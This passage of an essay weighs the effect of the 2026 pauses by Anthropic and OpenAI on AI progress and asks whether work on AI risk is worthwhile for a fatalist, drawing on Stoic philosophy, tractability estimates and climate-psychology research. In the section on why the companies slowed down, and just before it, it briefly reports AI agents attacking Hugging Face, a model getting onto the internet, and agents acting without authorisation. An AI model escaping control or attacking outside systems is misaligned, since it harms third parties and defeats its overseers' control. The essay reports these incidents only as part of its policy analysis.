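Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he admits smaller research projects have continued, though he expects them to make up for only part of the delay. He and Lifland are partly measuring different things, since a pause can take away much of a company's commercial lead while barely delaying the world's most capable AI. Both also have reasons to be biased, because Anthropic benefits if people think it made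 a large sacrifice, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown.

The history of OpenAI's models suggests why delaying pretraining might matter so little. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing that pretraining improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length. Anthropic could still make that kind of progress during its delay. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a similar delay could now set a company back more than it would have in 2024.

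Anthropic's less publicised 14-day rule might have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that nobody evades the rule. Companies could try to evade it, for example by describing capabilities work as safety research, which both versions of the rule exempt.

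The capability trend shows no pause. OpenAI's top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, which is almost exactly the usual rate. OpenAI's own measure of pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

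But we wouldn't expect the pauses to be visible in the index's trend even if they had worked as the companies claim. New models raise the index in jumps, so an 11-day delay is easy to miss. Anthropic's delay began only in November and affects a model it has not yet trained. The trend is good evidence that the pauses did not change the pace of AI much, but progress might still have been slightly faster without them.

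Attempts to slow AI had a more obvious effect on safeguards. OpenAI repaired weaknesses that agents could have used to escape, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. In 2026, OpenAI also suspended work on its most capable models while its rivals carried on, which contradicts the fatalist claim that competition prevents companies from stopping for even a few weeks. It is still unclear whether any company would accept a loss large enough to change when superintelligence arrives.

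### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents best explain when OpenAI paused. The company stopped work in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after a model got onto the internet. Pausing was most plainly in its own interest in these cases, because a worse escape could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Altman and Brockman say the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same.

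Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to incidents. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it, though the summer's break-ins may well have changed what the company considered safe. Pressure from staff is another possible cause. More than a thousand people in the industry had just signed the July letter. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Companies that compete hard for researchers have reason to listen to them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices.

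A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers the less flattering explanation that Anthropic can be cautious now because American companies have made their models harder to copy and their Chinese rivals have begun to fall behind. This would fit the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a longer lead allows more safety. It would also mean the caution might disappear if the lead did.

Others suspect a commercial motive. The September article in EconoTimes argued that a slowdown would help companies recover what they had spent and give them a respectable excuse if progress stalled. The second suggestion looks weak now that OpenAI's figures show pretraining speeding up. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that they rose about 7% that morning. But index funds had to buy the stock by the end of that day, so the announcement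 may have had little to do with the rise. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay before the share sale, listing it among the risks to its revenue. The company may have timed the announcement for publicity, but that doesn't mean the delay was fake.

The most serious charge is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for safety tests and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which hold back his Chinese rivals.

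The details of Amodei's proposal partly answer the charge. It would exempt small companies, but not one about to catch up with Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Anthropic may ask for something different in private. UA.News says that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

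The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies usually capture regulators this way. He thinks capture takes years and happens mostly out of sight. The debate about AI is public, and most of the public is wary of the industry. Amodei's critics and supporters could learn more from the text of a bill than from his motives. A rule that made every company wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research would most disadvantage the company with the best model, which in late 2026 was Anthropic.

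## Whether work on AI risk is worth doing if control is doubtful

The pauses of 2026 barely changed the pace of AI, so someone deciding whether to spend a career on AI risk might expect to achieve nothing. The fatalist's case ends with this claim that effort is futile, which philosophers were already debating in ancient Greece.

### The idle argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, which Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English, records the ancient version of the argument. A sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and calling a doctor won't change which, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero explains that philosophers called this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. He adds that it works just as well without fate, if we say instead that it has always been true that the man will recover.

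Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple events from connected ones. If Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does, his death on that day is a simple event. But Milo's wrestling at Olympia is a connected event, because he can't be fated to wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Recovery may likewise be connected to calling the doctor, so that the man is fated both to call her and to recover because he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply, but says it is hard to identify exactly where the version of the argument without fate goes wrong.

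Some ancient critics thought the Stoic position was still open to objection. Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But Carneades's objection is about whether the sick man is free to choose, and it gives the man no reason to think medicine is useless.

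The idle argument about AI would be that superintelligence will either kill everyone or not, so safety research is pointless. This fails for the same reason, since the research may be why people survive. But Chrysippus didn't show that doctors help. For centuries doctors treated fevers by draining their patients' blood, and a patient who knew how badly this worked would have been right not to see a doctor. A fatalist can similarly argue that a particular petition or treaty will have no effect, but this takes evidence about the petition or treaty, not just the claim that the future is already settled.

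### What one person's work could be worth

Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. The *ITN framework* page on the Effective Altruism Forum defines it as the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. If doubling the number of people working on a problem would solve 10% of it, its tractability is 0.1. The good that one more person would do is the tractability multiplied by the good done per percent solved and by the percentage that person adds to the resources. A hard problem can therefore still be worth working on if it is important and few people work on it.

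*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less than people think. It assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. For a problem ten times less tractable than the one above, that share would be 1%, so solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Few solvable problems are that hard. The exceptions include problems that nobody knows how to begin solving, such as teleportation. A thorough fatalist would say that controlling AI is one of them. That may be true of a permanent worldwide ban, but it is hard to believe about safeguards, which companies improved several times in 2026.

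Suppose someone is 90% sure that nothing can change whether AI causes human extinction. Suppose also that, if she is wrong, 10,000 people working on the problem would together cut the risk by one percentage point. The expected cut is a tenth of that, or 0.1 percentage points. On average, each person lowers the risk by one in 10 million, which for a population of 8 billion means about 800 lives saved in expectation.

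These inputs are invented, but they show how much difference fatalism makes. If she were 99% sure that nothing would help, the figure would be 80 lives, and at 99.9% it would be eight. She would have to be almost 99.99% sure before it fell below one.

Even so, 800 lives is an average. If the first people to join the field do the most useful work, an extra person might save only a tenth as many, or 80. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, compares AI safety with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. According to a *Summary* of her paper, a $10,000 donation to the foundation saves about 2.5 lives, so someone who gave that much every year for 40 years would save about 100. Work on AI risk could therefore be worthwhile without being the best use of the extra person's time. The comparison would favour AI work if it also counted future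 generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing.

### Acting on a tiny chance

Acting on a one-in-10-million chance of preventing a catastrophe can seem like buying a lottery ticket. In a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If you decide by multiplying the reward by the chance that he is honest, he can always promise enough to make you hand it over. Yudkowsky has long rejected arguments that rest on tiny chances of huge effects.

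*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* replies that sensible people guard against one-in-a-million risks all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours, and the failure rarely causes a fatal crash, but pilots still practise for it. The post suggests one in a million as a cautious limit, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging. The probability for the worker in the example is a tenth of that, but all 10,000 workers together have an expected effect of one in 1,000, well above the limit.

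It seems odd for the work to be reasonable for the group but foolish for each member. The post points out that almost any precaution can look pointless when divided into small enough parts. It estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who crossed one road a day this way for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of being seriously injured.

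Kosonen makes a similar point about an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose people can launch five million cheap defences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. Together they would succeed more than 99% of the time, but people who ignored one-in-a-million chances wouldn't launch any. She therefore thinks people should consider what the group can achieve. A commenter on the summary objects that nobody can choose what the rest of the group does, so each person should care only about her own effect. This objection is a problem for people who ignore small chances. Anyone else doesn't need the group argument, because her own share is worth 800 lives.

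A better objection is that nobody knows the chances. Airlines have decades of records on engine failures, while the figures for AI are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to support definite probabilities for very unlikely outcomes, and that it is sometimes reasonable to treat those probabilities as zero. For AI, the evidence may be too coarse to show whether work on risk has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction or the same chance of causing it.

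### Whether slowing AI could do harm

If work on AI risk is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, the harm cancels most of the benefit, and the 800 lives fall to 160. If it is as likely to harm as to help, its expected value is zero, however tractable the problem is:

| How sure she is that nothing can change the outcome | Work 50% likely to help | 60% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
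| 50% | 0 lives | 800 lives | 3,200 lives |
| 90% | 0 lives | 160 lives | 640 lives |
| 99% | 0 lives | 16 lives | 64 lives |

Work on AI risk could do harm. According to a comment on the tractability essay, Luke Muehlhauser, who has funded work on AI policy, said that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. He was presumably talking about proposals he had looked at closely, so a newcomer has reason to hesitate before assuming that hers is better.

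Slowing AI could do harm by creating a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that companies could suddenly put to work. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on AI progress during which chips continue to improve. When the ban ended, companies could immediately train much larger models, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. If the available compute had doubled every year of the ban, companies would have 32 times as much as when it began.

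The post found no such jump in the history of other technologies. This is weak evidence, because few technologies depend on a resource that keeps growing while development stops. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Companies might catch up to where they would otherwise have been, or they might resume at the old rate and stay five years behind. It says the outcome will probably fall between the two.

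A slowdown that also limited chips would carry less risk of a jump. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will also grow half as fast. Progress would then slow down instead of building up to a jump. But the paper models a gradual slowdown in compute, not a ban that ends overnight, so it supports limiting chips more than it supports a pause that leaves chip factories running.

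A second worry is that appeals for caution mostly persuade cautious people. If only the engineers who fear AI resign, the companies will be left with engineers who don't fear it. Grace discusses a similar objection about companies, raised by the blogger Scott Alexander. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem in the country that passed it, but not abroad. Grace also doubts that the developers' attitudes matter much. If a superintelligence would pursue its own goals no matter who built it, a careful owner would offer little protection. But if the main danger is that people misuse an obedient AI, who owns it matters a great deal.

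Others feared that campaigning for a slowdown would turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected such a campaign to fail and antagonize the whole field. She replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and she seems to have been right, since more than a thousand people in the industry signed the letter of July 2026.

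The most certain harm from delaying superintelligence is that some people would die waiting for new cures. Grace suspects, much as Aguirre does, that narrower AI tools could produce many of these cures in the meantime, but admits that others disagree. The better such tools turn out to be, the less harm a delay would do.

### When someone else would do it anyway

If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, the company may hire someone else. The effect of her refusal is then only the difference between her work and her replacement's, which could be small. This argument, known as replaceability, is probably the most common reason people give for joining a company whose goals worry them.

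However, people who refuse to work in an industry are rarely fully replaced. Their refusal forces employers to pay more, so employers hire somewhat fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts 2% more engineers but makes companies want 1% fewer. Each refusal would then reduce the number of engineers employed by 1/(1 + 2), or one third, according to a standard supply-and-demand calculation. If 300 people refused, the industry would have about 100 fewer engineers. These figures are also made up, but the reduction is zero only if companies will pay any price or the supply of equally good engineers is unlimited. Neither seems true of the AI industry, which has offered a single researcher a billion dollars.

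People who excuse building AI on the grounds that someone else would build it anyway should apply the same argument to safety work. If a safety organisation has 200 good applicants for one post, the person it hires adds only a little more than the runner-up would have. She may do more good in a job that nobody else wants.

Yudkowsky has applied the argument to whole companies. In a 2022 post that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that a year could be valuable, and not only for safety research. Relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind, as it did within weeks about covid in early 2020.

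A group can sometimes make its members harder to replace. In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the others had little reason to stay silent. The next year American physicists tried again. Grace describes how authors could send a paper to a journal and ask it to delay publication, so that they kept quiet without losing the credit to a rival. One of the results they held back showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme.

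Some individuals are also hard to replace because of whom they know or what they run. Meselson could argue against biological weapons directly to Kissinger. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories of the danger would bring a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. In 2026 Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace, but the frontier advanced about as fast as before, which suggests that convincing leaders is not enough. Even convinced leaders may need a law or an agreement that binds their rivals.

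### What a partial fatalist should work on

In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti and killed more than 100,000 people. The next month, one of magnitude 8.8 struck Chile. It released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500 people. The Haitian earthquake was much closer to a capital city, but Chile also had strict building codes. In Chrysippus's terms, the earthquakes were simple events, since nobody could have prevented them, but the number of deaths was connected to what people had built.

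Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can reason the same way. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that people can prevent it, but a 70% chance that they can improve its safeguards. If both kinds of work are otherwise equally difficult, she should choose prevention only if preventing AGI would be worth more than 70 times as much as improving its safeguards.

Whether work on AI risk is worth a fatalist's time depends on why they are a fatalist. Yudkowsky and Soares trust no safeguard made with present methods, so they think only work to prevent superintelligence from being built could save anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead have the fatalist work on how hospitals, banks and governments use AI.

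She could also try to gain time. Grace complains that people dismiss temporary delays and any rule that would miss even one dangerous project. She also finds it strange that AI safety researchers took on the enormous technical problem of making superintelligence safe but dismissed the political problem of slowing it down as too hard. Gaining time may take less skill than it seems. In Grace's view, even ignorant regulators slow things down, often without meaning to, whereas speeding up a particular technology takes some understanding of it. But clumsy rules might also slow safety research.

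Some preparations are useful whether or not anyone manages to delay AI. Software companies can fix security flaws before stronger hacking models spread, and governments can decide how to support people who lose their jobs to AI. This work is also less likely to backfire than trying to change the course of an AI race.

### What fatalism does to people

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky announced that his research institute was adopting a strategy called "death with dignity". He published it on April Fools' Day, but he meant the pessimism seriously. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive, and proposed that people try to improve the odds anyway and take pride in doing so. He measured dignity on a logarithmic scale, so a project earned one unit for doubling a small chance of survival, however small it was.

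On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, even though the first saves 8 million lives in expectation and the second saves 80 million. The scale is therefore a poor guide to choosing between projects in different circumstances, but it gives a pessimist a reason to continue when every absolute improvement looks tiny. Three years later, Yudkowsky was still campaigning for a ban.

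He may be unusual. The best evidence on how such beliefs affect people comes from research on climate change. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found in 2019 that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or to pay for measures against it. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found the same year that Americans who doubted that others would do enough tended to support climate policies more and to be more politically active, while those who doubted that humans could do anything about the problem tended to support such policies less.

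This suggests that fatalism discourages people more than pessimism does. But surveys can't show which came first, and people who don't want to make sacrifices may find it convenient to believe that sacrifices are useless. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, but they reduced the effort people put into a dull task that paid for planting trees.

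Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI, although the belief is common there too. Grace cites a nationally representative British survey in which people felt they had no control over AI's development, which they blamed on the power of companies or governments, or on the nature of technology. Losing hope would change little for most of them, since they were never going to work on AI. It would matter more among the few thousand people who build frontier models or write the rules for them. An engineer who thinks a slowdown is impossible has no reason to ask for one, and her colleagues may take her silence to mean that nobody else wants one. Rivals can end up in a race in a similar way, because each expects the other to race.
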